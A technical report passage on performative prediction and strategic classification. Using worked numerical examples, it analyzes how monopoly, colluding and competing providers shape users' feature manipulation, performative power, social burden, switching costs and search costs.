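Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish settings in which all providers share one population from settings in which each provider has its own. When populations are separate, a provider's data may also depend on its rivals' models, or each population may react only to its own provider. The mixture economy has one shared population, so its result is no reassurance about a small provider whose users cannot leave. Such a provider may have a monopoly's power over its own users even if it has little power over the whole population.

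Corollary 3 describes an equilibrium, but providers may not reach one. In the model of Piliouras and Yu, forecasters such as hedge funds repeatedly adjust their predictions of the same outcome, and each has a fixed weight that could represent its capital. Their predictions converge if they adjust slowly enough. But at any fixed speed of adjustment, the process can become chaotic if their combined influence is large enough, so that tiny initial differences can lead to very different paths. Each additional forecaster in this model adds to the total influence, whereas providers in the mixture economy divide a fixed total, so adding providers there does not by itself create the strong combined influence that can lead to chaos.

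### Collusion

If all $C$ providers in a mixture economy agree to deploy the same new model, every user's data change just as they would under a monopoly. The providers' combined power equals the monopoly's power $P$, and their best shared model is the performatively optimal one. In the video example, ten colluding sites would raise their forecasts from 1.26 to 1.41.

Such an agreement would be fragile. If nine sites forecast 1.41, the tenth does best with a forecast of about 1.29, which is much closer to what people watch. It still benefits from the extra viewing the others cause, because its loss covers all viewers, so each site has a reason to leave the agreement. Common ownership, where the same investors hold shares in many competitors, could weaken this incentive, and Hardt and colleagues mention it as one reason why providers might collude. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider it an open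 question how performative power changes under common ownership and mergers.

Competition can lead to much worse predictions than collusion. In the example from Miller and colleagues with models between −1 and 1, a monopoly or a group of colluding providers would choose −1 or 1, the models with the lowest performative risk. With four or more providers in a mixture economy with the same data and loss, the only symmetric equilibrium is the stable point, zero. Each provider then has the highest performative risk possible when all deploy the same model, but none can lower its risk alone. The example does not show whether users would be better off under collusion, because the loss measures only what the providers care about.

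Narang and colleagues estimated the size of such differences in a simulation of two ride-hailing providers, based on data from Uber and Lyft in Boston. Each provider sets prices at eleven locations, and demand depends on both providers' prices. Its objective is revenue minus a small penalty for moving prices away from a reference level. They compared three outcomes:

| How the providers set prices | Combined objective, as a share of the best possible |
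|---|---|
| Jointly, to maximize their combined objective | 100% |
| Separately, with each accounting for its effect on demand (Nash equilibrium) | about 90% |
| Separately, with each retraining on past demand (stable equilibrium) | about 83% |

Narang and colleagues call the joint outcome the social optimum, but it counts only the two providers' interests and is what they would choose if they colluded. When both providers accounted for how demand reacts, they charged more and served fewer riders at most locations than when both ignored it, and both earned more revenue. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the researchers assumed that a 50% price increase would reduce demand by 75%, rather than estimating riders' reactions from the data. Riders in this simulation can also compare prices and switch providers, so the results do not test the dilution in the mixture economy.

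## Theory: one provider and people who adjust their features

The bounds on steering take a provider's performative power as given. Hardt and colleagues use strategic classification, the model behind the loan example, to study where that power comes from. In this model, a provider's power depends on how much people are willing to spend on changing their features.

### How far people will move

In the simplest version, there is one provider, and everyone wants to use its service whatever rule it applies. Acceptance is worth $\gamma$ to each user. Users may also have an alternative, such as a loan from a relative. The most they will spend on acceptance is then their surplus utility $\Delta\gamma$, which is $\gamma$ minus the value of the alternative, or zero if the alternative is worth more. As in the loan example, they change their features only if acceptance costs them at most $\Delta\gamma$,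 and then only as much as they need to. The applicant with a credit score of 620 was willing to pay $300 to qualify for a loan worth $500. If her brother offers her a loan worth $250, her surplus utility is only $250, so she leaves her score alone.

The features that a user $u$ would pay to reach from her original features $x_{\text{orig}}(u)$ form the set

$$\mathcal{X}_{\Delta\gamma}(u) = \{x : c(x_{\text{orig}}(u), x) \le \Delta\gamma\}$$

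Whatever rule the provider deploys, the user's features stay inside this set. This gives an upper bound on performative power, Lemma 4:

$$P \le \frac{1}{n} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\; \sup_{x' \in \mathcal{X}_{\Delta\gamma}(u)} \mathrm{dist}(x(u), x')$$

The right-hand side is the average distance from users' current features to the farthest features that they would pay for. Corollary 6 gives a simpler but looser bound:

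$$P \le 2L\,\Delta\gamma$$

Here $L$ is the largest ratio of distance to cost between any two sets of features, not the Lipschitz constant of the loss as before. The bound has a factor of 2 because a user may already have changed her features. Her current features cost at most $\Delta\gamma$ to reach from her original ones, and so do her new ones, so going from current to new costs at most $2\Delta\gamma$. Multiplying by $L$ converts this cost into a distance. In the loan example a point costs $10, so $L$ is 0.1 points per dollar and the bound is 100 points, which the brother's offer halves.

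If the alternative is worth at least $\gamma$, the bound is zero, so even a provider with no rivals has no performative power when nobody would spend money or effort to win its approval. The bound rules out almost nothing when $L$ is very large. For example, a creator can put a misleading title on a video with almost no effort, so $L$ is very large if the distance reflects harm to viewers.

### One threshold for everyone

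An example made up for this report shows how far below the bound a provider can be. Each person has one feature $x$, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and has a positive label with probability $x^2$. The cost of a move equals the distance moved, $\gamma$ is 0.2, and there is no alternative. The provider accepts everyone at or above a threshold and wants to make as few mistakes as possible.

If nobody could manipulate their features, the provider would accept people whose chance of a positive label is at least one half, so its threshold would be $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.707$. If people do react to this threshold, everyone who starts at 0.507 or above qualifies, and the share of mistakes rises from 19.5% to 24.7%. Ex-post optimization, which takes the reaction into account, raises the threshold by $\gamma$ to 0.907, so only people who start at 0.707 or above find it worthwhile to qualify. The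 provider then accepts 29.3% of the population, the same people it would accept if nobody could manipulate their features, and its mistakes fall back to 19.5%. The 20% of people who start between 0.707 and 0.907 raise their feature by 0.1 on average.

In Hardt and colleagues' rule for a single feature whose cost equals distance, the ex-post threshold is the threshold that ignores manipulation plus $\Delta\gamma$. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) extends this rule to classifiers that add up several features with weights $w_j$. If raising feature $j$ costs $\alpha_j$ per unit, people spend their money on the feature with the highest $w_j/\alpha_j$, which raises their total score most per dollar. The provider then has to raise its threshold by $\gamma \max_j (w_j/\alpha_j)$. People may therefore spend all their money on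 a feature with a small weight if it is cheap enough to change.

To find the provider's performative power in the example, suppose that its current threshold is 0.707 and it raises the threshold to 0.907. People who start between 0.707 and 0.907 move up by 0.1 on average. Those who start between 0.507 and 0.707 had moved up to the old threshold, but the new one is too far for them to reach, so they return to their original features, also a distance of 0.1 on average. Since 40% of people move by an average of 0.1, the average distance over the whole population is 0.04. Lowering the threshold by 0.2 gives the same average, and no other change gives a larger one, so $P$ is 0.04. Corollary 6, with $L = 1$, gives a bound of 0.4.

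The bound is ten times too high because it allows for everyone moving by 0.4. A common threshold has no effect on people who start too far below it to reach it or who are already above it. Most of those in between can reach it for less than $\gamma$. With a threshold of 0.907, only people who start at exactly 0.707 move the full 0.2, and changing the threshold to make others move further would make these people move less or not at all.

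Hardt and colleagues also show that, in this kind of setting, performative power is at least half of $\Delta\gamma$ multiplied by the share of people who start within half of $\Delta\gamma$ above the old threshold. In the example, this bound is 0.01. The provider therefore has some power whenever $\Delta\gamma$ is positive and some people start in that range.

### A separate rule for each person

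A provider that can treat people differently can shift their features much more. In Proposition 5, each user's features include an identity number that the user cannot change, and the provider may use any rule, including one that depends on this number. The bound in Lemma 4 then holds with equality. The rule constructed in the proof accepts each user only at the features farthest from the current ones that the user would still be willing to adopt. Someone at 0.3 in the example would have to move to 0.5, and the effort would cancel out her whole gain from being accepted. (As before, people who would just break even make the change.) With such rules $P$ is 0.22, more than five times as high as with a common threshold.

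Some of these personal rules would accept people only if they lowered their scores. For someone who started at 0.6 and moved to 0.707, for example, the farthest point within her reach is 0.4. The provider would also have to know everyone's original features, and if it did, it could accept the people who started at 0.707 or above without asking anyone to change. A provider that wants accurate predictions would therefore have no reason to use the rule in the proof, although one that profits from the changes themselves might.

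Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarize the single-provider results by saying that a monopoly maximizes performative power. This claim is too strong for a monopoly that applies one threshold to everyone. In the example, such a monopoly has less than a fifth of the power it would have if it set a separate rule for each person.

### Who pays for the provider's accuracy

Raising the threshold to 0.907 makes the provider as accurate as it would be if manipulation were impossible, but it leaves users who start between 0.507 and 0.907 worse off. Those who start between 0.707 and 0.907 would have qualified under the old threshold without changing their feature. They now have to raise it to 0.907, which takes a change of almost 0.2 for someone just above 0.707 and very little for someone just below 0.907. Those who start between 0.507 and 0.707 could have qualified under the old threshold by raising their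 feature, but the new one requires a larger change than they are willing to make.

Hardt and colleagues point out that when there is no alternative, ex-post optimization can leave some users with a net utility of zero and so transfer their entire utility to the provider. In the example, this happens only to people who start at exactly 0.707. On average, those who move spend only half of their gain. Despite the word "transfer", the provider need not receive what users spend. In the loan example, the money goes to the stranger whose credit card account the applicant joins, and the lender gets only better decisions.

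Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define social burden as the average cost that people with a positive label would have to pay to qualify, whether or not they actually pay it. The table shows the burden in the example for three thresholds:

| Threshold | Share accepted | Share of mistakes | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 49.3% | 24.7% | 0.063 |
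| 0.85 | 35.0% | 20.0% | 0.131 |
| 0.907 | 29.3% | 19.5% | 0.169 |

Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, a provider that becomes more accurate than it is with the threshold that ignores manipulation also increases the social burden. But giving up a little accuracy can reduce the burden considerably. With a threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.907, the provider would misclassify an additional 0.5% of people, and the burden would be 23% lower. Milli and colleagues argue for weighing accuracy against social burden and often choosing a threshold between the extremes.

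They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the provider becomes more accurate. Suppose that moving takes some people twice as much effort as others. With a threshold of 0.907, a person who starts at 0.75 normally puts in 0.157 of effort and qualifies. Someone who starts at the same point but needs twice the effort would have to put in 0.314, which is more than acceptance is worth, so they give up, although both people have the same chance of a positive label.

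An alternative reduces what people spend to be accepted, even if they never use the alternative. If it is worth 0.1, then $\Delta\gamma$ is 0.1 and the ex-post threshold is 0.807. The provider still accepts the same 29.3% of people, but only 10% of the population has to move, and by 0.05 on average, so total spending falls by three quarters. Starting from a threshold of 0.707, $P$ also falls by three quarters, from 0.04 to 0.01, because half as many people react and each moves half as far. The bound in Corollary 6 only halves, to 0.2. The person who starts at 0.707 now spends 0.1 to get something worth 0.2, which leaves her as well off as she would be with the alternative.

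### If people react differently

All of these results assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, trace the heavy social burden of the resulting rules to their high threshold. Among all assumptions about behavior under which people never spend more than $\gamma$ and never lose out when the threshold falls, assuming perfect responses leads, under mild conditions, to the highest ex-post threshold.

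The difference can be large. If half of the people in the example never change their features, the ex-post threshold is 0.8 and the social burden is 0.102. A provider that wrongly assumed everyone was strategic would choose 0.907, which would raise the social burden to 0.169 and the error rate from 20.9% to 22.6%. Retraining would not lead it to 0.8 either, because such a mixed population has no stable model. The threshold would keep moving between 0.707 and about 0.79.

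Jagadeesan and colleagues also looked for the predicted jumps in real scores. Credit scores in a 2003 dataset show no jump at 620, which was then a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, although lenders may also have used other information and other cutoffs. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cutoffs, because teachers adjusted the scores of students who had narrowly missed them. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures. The teachers knew the rule exactly and had full control over the score, which is rarely true of the people a model classifies.

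People can respond poorly to a rule even when they know it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people how a relative should divide ten hours among parts of a college application, and showed them the true weight of each part. With two parts of similar weight, 21 of 27 people found a best division. With four parts of unequal weight, only 1 of 24 did, and people gave the most important part about four hours too few. The task was hypothetical, so people with more at stake might do better. Such errors can also hurt the provider if they cause more qualified people than unqualified people to fall short.

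*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that small errors can have large effects when people have to guess the rule. Suppose everyone in the example believes the threshold is 0.897 when it is 0.907. Everyone who moves stops just short, and the share of people who qualify falls from 29.3% to 9.3%. A provider can also create such errors on purpose. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* studies institutions that lead people to react to one model while using another to decide the outcome. Assuming that people know the rule excludes this form of influence.

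The model also assumes that labels stay the same when people change their features, so that their effort is wasted from the provider's point of view. Shrivastava and colleagues consider this assumption often too restrictive, because coursework, for example, can make a student better prepared. In their model, a person's chance of a positive label changes along with the features. Someone in the example who moved from 0.707 to 0.907 would raise her chance from 50% to 82%. The provider would want a slightly higher threshold, about 0.92, because a demanding threshold would now improve the people who meet it. Its performative power over their features, starting from 0.707, would still be 0.04, so $P$ alone cannot distinguish real improvement from feature manipulation.

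## Theory: two competing providers and what happens to feature manipulation

A provider without rivals has power over people's features because they will put effort into meeting its demands. Hardt and colleagues also studied two providers offering the same service and proved that neither has any performative power in equilibrium, however much people value the service. People in the model may still manipulate their features just as much as before, although a later paper took the result to mean that they no longer have a reason to.

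### The model

Two providers offer identical services, and acceptance by either is worth $\gamma$. Each publishes a threshold for the same single feature. People know both thresholds and can switch providers without penalty. Each person picks the provider that leaves her better off after accounting for any effort needed to qualify. If both leave her equally well off, she picks the one with the lower threshold, or chooses at random if the thresholds are the same. She then responds to that provider's threshold as she would if it were the only provider.

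A provider gains one unit for each person it accepts who has a positive label, loses one for each person it accepts who has a negative label, and gets nothing from anyone else. Without a rival, it would choose the same threshold as a provider trying to make the fewest mistakes. Its action set contains only thresholds at which it would not lose money, given its rival's current threshold.

### How far the thresholds fall

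In the population from the single-provider example, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and someone who starts at $x$ has a positive label with probability $x^2$. (The figures for this population are this report's calculations from Hardt and colleagues' equations.) A provider without rivals would set its threshold at 0.907. If two providers start there and split the applicants evenly, each gains 6.9 units per 100 people in the population. If one of them then lowers its threshold to 0.897, everyone who can qualify goes to it, and its gain doubles to 13.8 units. Its rival then has a reason to set an even lower threshold.

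The undercutting stops when there is nothing left to win. Let $\xi(\theta)$ be the lowest starting point from which the threshold $\theta$ is worth reaching, so that $c(\xi(\theta), \theta) = \gamma$. By Proposition 12, it is an equilibrium for both providers to use the threshold $\theta^*$ exactly when

$$\Pr\big[\,y = 1 \mid x_{\text{orig}} \ge \xi(\theta^*)\,\big] = \frac{1}{2}$$

At the equilibrium threshold, half of the people accepted have positive labels, so each provider's gains and losses cancel. In the example, the share of positive labels among people who start at $\xi$ or above is $(1 + \xi + \xi^2)/3$. This share equals one half when $\xi$ is 0.366, which puts the equilibrium threshold at 0.566.

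Neither provider can earn more by changing its threshold. Raising it would drive away all its users and leave its profit at zero. Lowering it by 0.01 would attract everyone, but the additional people accepted would have only about a 13% chance of a positive label, and the provider would lose 0.7 units per 100 people.

The equilibrium share is one half only because a provider gains as much from a good acceptance as it loses from a bad one. If a lender lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, the share would have to be 80%.

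Proposition 12 also requires that fewer than half of all people have positive labels, a requirement that Hardt and colleagues do not spell out. People with higher features are more likely to have a positive label, so the share of positive labels among those accepted rises with the threshold. At a very low threshold everyone is accepted, and the share is the same as in the whole population. It can therefore pass through one half only if it starts below one half, as it does in the example, where a third of people have positive labels.

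Suppose instead that the probability of a positive label were $\sqrt{x}$, so that two thirds of people had one. Every threshold would then be profitable, and each provider could always take the whole market by setting its threshold slightly below the other's. Proposition 7, the zero-power result, describes a symmetric equilibrium, and none would exist here. The thresholds would fall until everyone qualified without effort. Nobody would manipulate their features, but the reason would be that most people are worth accepting.

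### Why neither provider has power

Proposition 7 is that at a symmetric equilibrium, with the action set limited to thresholds that do not lose money, each provider has

$$P = 0$$

To see why, suppose that both thresholds are at 0.566 and one provider raises its own to 0.6. Someone who starts at 0.5 would now have to raise her feature by 0.1 to qualify there, so she goes to the rival, where she still needs to raise it by only 0.066. Her feature therefore stays at 0.566. Someone who starts at 0.9 already qualifies at both providers. She moves to the rival because of the rule for ties, and her feature stays at 0.9. The provider has lost all its users without changing any of their features, because the rival's threshold is still 0.566.

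Lowering the threshold would change people's features, but the action set excludes it because the provider would lose money. None of the remaining actions has any effect on features.

The formal proof goes through a more general bound, Proposition 11, which covers any state in which both providers use the same threshold $\theta$:

$$P \le L \min\big(c(\theta_{\min}, \theta),\, \gamma\big) + L\,\gamma\, p_{\text{reach}}$$

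Here $\theta_{\min}$ is the lowest threshold in the provider's action set, $p_{\text{reach}}$ is the share of people who would change their features to reach $\theta_{\min}$ but not $\theta$, and $L$ again converts cost into distance. The first term accounts for people who have already changed their features to qualify and would now need to change them less. The second accounts for people who would start changing their features because the new threshold is within reach. At the equilibrium, $\theta_{\min}$ is the current threshold, and both terms are zero.

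A provider whose rival has the same threshold can therefore change people's features only by lowering its own. Its performative power depends on how far its threshold is above the lowest one it can set without a loss. If both thresholds were still at 0.907, either provider could drop to 0.566 without a loss, so its power would be 0.04, the same as that of the single provider in the earlier example. Having a rival therefore doesn't guarantee the zero power in Proposition 7, which describes a market where competition has already pushed both thresholds down to that lowest level.

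### The likeness to price competition

Hardt and colleagues compare the result to Bertrand competition, a model Joseph Bertrand proposed in 1883. Two sellers offer the same good, and buyers go to the cheaper one. If one charges more than cost, the other can take the whole market by charging slightly less. The price therefore falls to cost, and even with only two sellers, neither makes a profit. In the model of competing providers, the threshold corresponds to the price, and the threshold at which a provider breaks even corresponds to the cost.

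The same logic appears in *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (Hancart, 2025), a model of hiring and college admissions. Two organizations each publish a test and a rule for whom to accept. Candidates cannot change their ability, and each can apply to only one organization. If the average candidate is not worth accepting, both organizations relax their rules until they make no profit, and end up accepting some candidates who failed the test. If the average candidate is worth accepting, both accept everyone and still make a profit, because they cannot relax their rules any further.

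The comparison with prices is imperfect because a seller receives the price, but a provider gains nothing from what people spend on manipulation. Also, a seller at the Bertrand price breaks even on every sale, while a provider breaks even only on average. In the example, the provider expects to lose on everyone who starts between 0.366 and 0.707 and to make up the loss on those who start higher.

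### Do people stop manipulating?

*Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) summarizes the finding as showing that, when people can choose between competing providers, "individuals have no incentive to perform costly manipulations to their features". The example shows that choice between providers does not guarantee this. At the equilibrium threshold of 0.566, someone who starts at 0.45 loses 0.116 by manipulating her features and gains 0.2 from being accepted. She has an incentive to manipulate because no provider will accept her with less manipulation.

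Everyone who starts from 0.366 up to 0.566 is in the same position. They are 20% of the population and they raise their feature by 0.1 on average, exactly as with one provider. The people who manipulate are different, however, and competition makes a large difference in other ways:

| | One provider | Two competing providers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.907 | 0.566 |
| Starting points of those who manipulate | 0.707 to 0.907 | 0.366 to 0.566 |
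| Share who manipulate | 20% | 20% |
| Average change in their feature | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share accepted | 29.3% | 63.4% |
| Share of mistakes | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Social burden | 0.169 | 0.026 |

Users gain from this competition, even though the total amount of manipulation does not fall. More than twice as many users are accepted, and the social burden falls by 85%. After subtracting what they spend, users' average gain from the service rises from 0.039 to 0.107. The providers' decisions get worse, with as many mistakes as if they had rejected everyone.

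Competition can even increase the number of people who manipulate. The number stays the same in this example because people are spread evenly. Suppose instead that they are most common at 0 and become steadily rarer toward 1. A single provider would still set its threshold at 0.907, and 7.7% of people would manipulate. With two providers, the threshold would be 0.749 and 14.1% would manipulate, because more people are within reach of the lower threshold. If people were instead concentrated near the higher threshold, competition could reduce the number who manipulate.

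Some people manipulate in every equilibrium to which Proposition 7 applies, not only in these examples. Hardt and colleagues assume that there are people at every value of the feature, so some always start between $\xi(\theta^*)$ and $\theta^*$, and these people manipulate. The equilibrium condition accounts for them by counting everyone from $\xi(\theta^*)$ upward as accepted.

The summary conflates a change in features with their level. Performative power measures how far a provider could move people from where they are now, but in equilibrium some people have already spent resources changing their features to get there. Similarly, buyers still pay for goods at the Bertrand price, even though no seller can charge more.

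With a single provider, nobody manipulates if the alternative is worth as much as acceptance, because the surplus utility is then zero. This result does not support the stronger claim, because a rival that offers the identical service also has a threshold. Its service is worth the full $\gamma$ only to people who already meet that threshold. Someone who starts at 0.45 has to give up 0.116 in utility to be accepted by either provider.

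In their later review, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the result as zero performative power with two providers and do not claim that manipulation ends. Shekhtman and Dean mention that stronger claim only when discussing earlier research. In their own model, users choose among providers but cannot change their features. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) also studies competing classifiers whose users choose between them without manipulating. Proposition 7 does not justify this simplification, but it is legitimate because, as Shekhtman and Dean point out, changing one's features is often costly or impossible.

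Two narrower statements do hold in the model. If only one provider raises its threshold, no user manipulates their features to meet it, because the other provider still accepts people at the old threshold. Users also don't manipulate their features if either provider would accept them unchanged. For example, a user who starts at 0.52 and faces thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5 goes to the second provider without changing her feature, although she would have raised it by 0.08 if the first had been the only provider.

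### How much depends on ruling out losses

If the action set includes thresholds at which a provider loses money, each provider's performative power in the example is 0.04 again. A provider would exert this power by lowering its threshold from 0.566 to 0.366. People who start between 0.166 and 0.366 would then change their features to qualify, and those who had changed theirs to reach 0.566 would return to their original features. The provider would accept 83% of the population, 40% of whom have positive labels, and lose 17 units per 100 people.

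Few providers could keep that up, so there is a good case for excluding it. Smaller losses are more plausible, and they give a provider some power. A provider that lowers its threshold by 0.01 loses 0.7 units per 100 people and moves people by an average of 0.004. A provider with outside funding or a profitable second business could accept such a loss, especially if it expected to recover the money later. Zero is therefore a good approximation of a provider's power only if the provider cannot afford to lose much.

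### People who clear both thresholds

The rule for ties matters because people who start above both thresholds don't have to change their features to meet either one, so nothing in the model gives them a reason to prefer the provider with the lower threshold. Hardt and colleagues assume that they choose that provider anyway. Bertrand's model doesn't require such an assumption, because every buyer saves money by going to the cheaper seller.

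If people who clear both thresholds chose at random instead, a shared threshold of 0.566 would no longer be an equilibrium. One provider could raise its own to 0.707. It would lose everyone who starts lower, on whom it was losing money, and keep half of those who start higher. Its gain would rise from zero to 6.9 units per 100 people.

The thresholds would settle at about 0.805, the point at which half of the people who *manipulate* have positive labels. Each provider would gain 6.2 units per 100 people and could lower its threshold to about 0.66 before it made a loss. Its performative power would be about 0.037, almost as high as the 0.04 for a provider without rivals. Free switching and identical services are therefore not enough to reduce performative power to zero, even when loss-making thresholds are excluded.

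The assumption is still defensible, because someone who is unsure of her score has a reason to prefer the lower threshold. In Hancart's model no candidate is certain to pass the test, so everyone prefers the more lenient organization, and profits fall to zero without any special rule for ties. But that preference must be weak among people who are almost certain to pass, and a small advantage of another kind could outweigh it.

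### When switching is costly

Hardt and colleagues assume that users can leave at no cost. Suppose instead that leaving a provider costs $s$, measured in the same units as the cost of changing one's feature, and that each provider already has half the users. A provider can then raise its threshold by up to $s$ before users leave, because until that point meeting the higher threshold costs them less than switching.

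Suppose both providers set their thresholds at 0.566 and the switching cost is 0.05. If one provider raises its threshold by 0.04, a user who starts at 0.5 raises her feature by another 0.04 and stays, because the extra change is less than the switching cost. If it raises the threshold by 0.07, she leaves. A rise of 0.05 has the largest effect, assuming that users stay when staying and switching are equally good. Most of the provider's users who had been changing their features to qualify then change them more, some who had qualified without any change start to make one, and those who were close to giving up return to their original features.

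Among the provider's own users, the average distance is

$$2\gamma s - s^2$$

or 0.0175 with these numbers. Over the users of both providers it is half as large, about 0.009. When the switching cost reaches $\gamma$, the formula gives 0.04, so the provider has as much power over its own users as if it had no rival. This is much like the small provider in the mixture economy, whose users could not leave.

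The provider would also gain 1.7 units per 100 people at the higher threshold of 0.616, compared with zero at 0.566, so the old equilibrium would no longer hold. How high the thresholds would go depends on how many people have yet to choose a provider, because the providers still have to compete for them.

Economists have studied the same problem with prices. *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, a survey by Klemperer (2005), explains that switching costs give sellers market power over buyers who have already chosen, and that sellers compete beforehand to win those buyers. They offer a bargain at first and charge high prices later. In the simplest models, the bargain exactly compensates buyers for the later prices. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Farrell and Klemperer, adds that competition for new customers can adequately replace ordinary competition and is sometimes even fiercer.

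A provider with a threshold could do the equivalent by accepting newcomers easily, perhaps at a loss, and becoming more demanding once they are settled. An action set that excludes every temporary loss leaves out the first step, so it suits a market where people switch freely better than one where they don't.

Klemperer concludes that switching costs raise sellers' profits and reduce welfare in most theoretical models, though he found little convincing empirical evidence when he wrote. He also describes a "fat-cat" effect among sellers who must charge old and new customers the same price. The seller with more locked-in customers charges more, because it has more to gain from them than from newcomers, and this makes it easier for new sellers to enter. By analogy, a provider with many settled users and one threshold for everyone would set a stricter threshold than a small rival, and would gradually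 lose newcomers to that rival.

Feature manipulation can create a switching cost. Klemperer's switching costs include any investment that is specific to one seller and that a customer would have to repeat for another. In the model, both providers use the same feature, so someone who has raised it to satisfy one provider keeps that improvement when switching to the other. But a video creator who has adapted her channel to one site's ranking rule may have to start again on another site. The more she has done to satisfy the first site, the more that site can demand of her before she leaves.

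### When people do not know the thresholds

Competition can fail completely if people have to spend even a little time or money to find out what each provider requires. *Consumer Search* (Ellison, 2022), a set of lectures, presents the economic version of this result, the Diamond paradox. Several sellers offer the same good, and buyers pay a small search cost for each price they look up. If all sellers charged near cost, any one could charge slightly more without losing its visitors, because looking elsewhere would cost buyers more than they would save. Each seller has this incentive until the price reaches the monopoly level. No seller gains by charging less, since buyers don't see a lower price until they visit.

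The argument also applies when thresholds are hidden. Suppose half of the people visit each provider first, learn its threshold on arrival, and have to pay to learn the other provider's. If both thresholds were 0.566, each provider would gain by raising its own slightly, because almost all its visitors who could still qualify would stay. Both thresholds would keep rising until they reached 0.907, the threshold a single provider would set. Each provider could then lower its threshold by 0.2 and still make a profit, so it would have power of 0.04 over its own visitors and 0.02 over the whole population.

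The jump from one extreme to the other depends on everyone having to pay to search. Ellison also describes a model by Stahl in which some buyers compare prices for free. Prices then vary from seller to seller and fall toward cost as the share of these buyers grows. But if that share stays fixed, prices move toward the monopoly level as the number of sellers grows very large. A provider's power therefore depends on how many people compare thresholds, and adding providers does not make up for a lack of comparison.

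Providers may also prefer to keep people uninformed. In a model by Wilson that Ellison discusses, a seller makes its price slightly harder to find, so more buyers visit its rival first. The rival then raises its price, which lets the first seller raise its own and end up better off. Providers may also have a reason unrelated to competition, because work by Cohen and colleagues, cited in *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), shows that releasing only part of the information about a classifier can improve its accuracy.

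### When the services are not identical

If one service is better, its provider can demand more before people prefer the other. Suppose that acceptance by provider A is worth 0.21 and acceptance by provider B is still worth 0.2. People who clear both thresholds now have a reason to choose A, even if its threshold is higher, and providers make their money on these people. We therefore can't assume that A will simply set its threshold 0.01 above B's, with both close to 0.566.

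With its threshold near 0.566, B would attract mainly people who have to change their features to qualify, and too few of them have positive labels for B to avoid a loss. B can avoid one only if its threshold is at least 0.805. A can therefore set its own at about 0.815 and serve everyone who qualifies, assuming that indifferent people choose the better service. Its performative power would be about 0.044, as much as if B did not exist. A small difference in quality has a large effect for the same reason that the rule for ties does.

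People may also disagree about which service is better. A provider that raises its threshold then loses only those without a strong preference for it, as a shop does when it raises its prices. But such differences in preference don't always weaken competition. *Pricing, product diversity, and search costs* combines them with search costs in one model, which includes the Bertrand and Diamond results as limiting cases. Prices rise with search costs, but making the products more different can at first lower prices, because people then look at more of them.

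Limited places have a more direct effect. A full provider gains nothing from attracting more applicants, so it has no reason to make its test easier than its rival's. Hancart shows that when more candidates pass than the two organizations can take, there is an equilibrium in which both use the most difficult test available. Without capacity limits, he finds that both use the easiest test that still gives them useful information. University places and jobs are limited, though loans and video accounts may be close to unlimited.

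Providers may also compete on something other than admission. When Hancart lets employers offer wages, they compete by paying more and go back to difficult tests. Similarly, lenders that can compete on interest rates might keep demanding high credit scores. Competition would then make loans cheaper without making it easier to qualify for one.

### When the providers collude

As in the mixture economy, two providers that collude have the same power as a monopoly. If both raise their thresholds from 0.566 to 0.907 at the same time, nobody can escape by switching. People who start between 0.366 and 0.566 return to their original features, while those who start between 0.707 and 0.907 begin to raise theirs to the new threshold. Features move by an average of 0.04 over the whole population, although neither provider could have moved anyone by raising its threshold alone.

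Each provider would gain 6.9 units per 100 people from the agreement, but could double that by secretly undercutting the other. The incentive to do so is much stronger than in the mixture economy, where a provider that breaks the agreement wins no additional users. It is weaker if the rival can respond quickly, because the extra gain then lasts only until the rival lowers its own threshold. Published thresholds help users compare providers, but they also make it easier for each provider to monitor the other and respond.

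## Theory and simulation: users who switch instead of changing their features

In the model of two competing providers, people can both switch providers and manipulate their features. In Shekhtman and Dean's model, users have fixed features and can only decide which providers to use, and how much. This model shows what happens to a provider's data when people move between providers, but not whether competition stops manipulation, since it assumes that nobody manipulates.

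### The strategic usage model

Each user $i$ has features $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ (whether she can repay a loan, for example). Each provider $j$ has a classifier $h_j$. Users want to be accepted whatever their true label. The utility $u(x_i, h_j)$ is therefore positive if provider $j$ accepts user $i$, and zero or negative if it doesn't. It may be larger for someone who clears the bar easily. The user chooses an amount of usage $A_{ij} \ge 0$ for each provider, such as the number of loans she takes, to maximize

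$$\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, u(x_i, h_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{q}\Big(\sum_{j} A_{ij}\Big)^{q}, \qquad q > 1$$

The second term is the cost of heavy use, and because $q$ is above 1, each extra unit costs more than the last. The best response is to use only the provider that offers the highest utility $u_{\max}$, in the amount

$$u_{\max}^{1/(q-1)}$$

At that amount, one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. (The paper's main text prints the exponent with the wrong sign, but the appendix has it right.) If $q = 2$ and three lenders offer utilities of 3, 2 and −1, the user takes 3 units from the first lender and nothing from the others. If several lenders tie for the highest utility, she can split her usage among them however she likes. She doesn't use any lender if none accepts her.

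A provider trains only on its own users, weighted by how much they use it, and learns neither the features nor the labels of anyone else. A lender will therefore find out when it wrongly accepts a bad borrower, who will turn up, but not when it wrongly rejects a good one, who will stay away.

The model makes two more assumptions. Users know every provider's classifier, and at least one available classifier is right about everybody.

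### Why retraining can go on forever

Shekhtman and Dean use an example with five users and two providers to prove that retraining on current users may never settle. Suppose the providers are lenders and the features are income and savings, each high ($+1$) or low ($-1$). Two users are high on both and will repay. The other three will default. One of them is high only on income, one only on savings, and one on neither.

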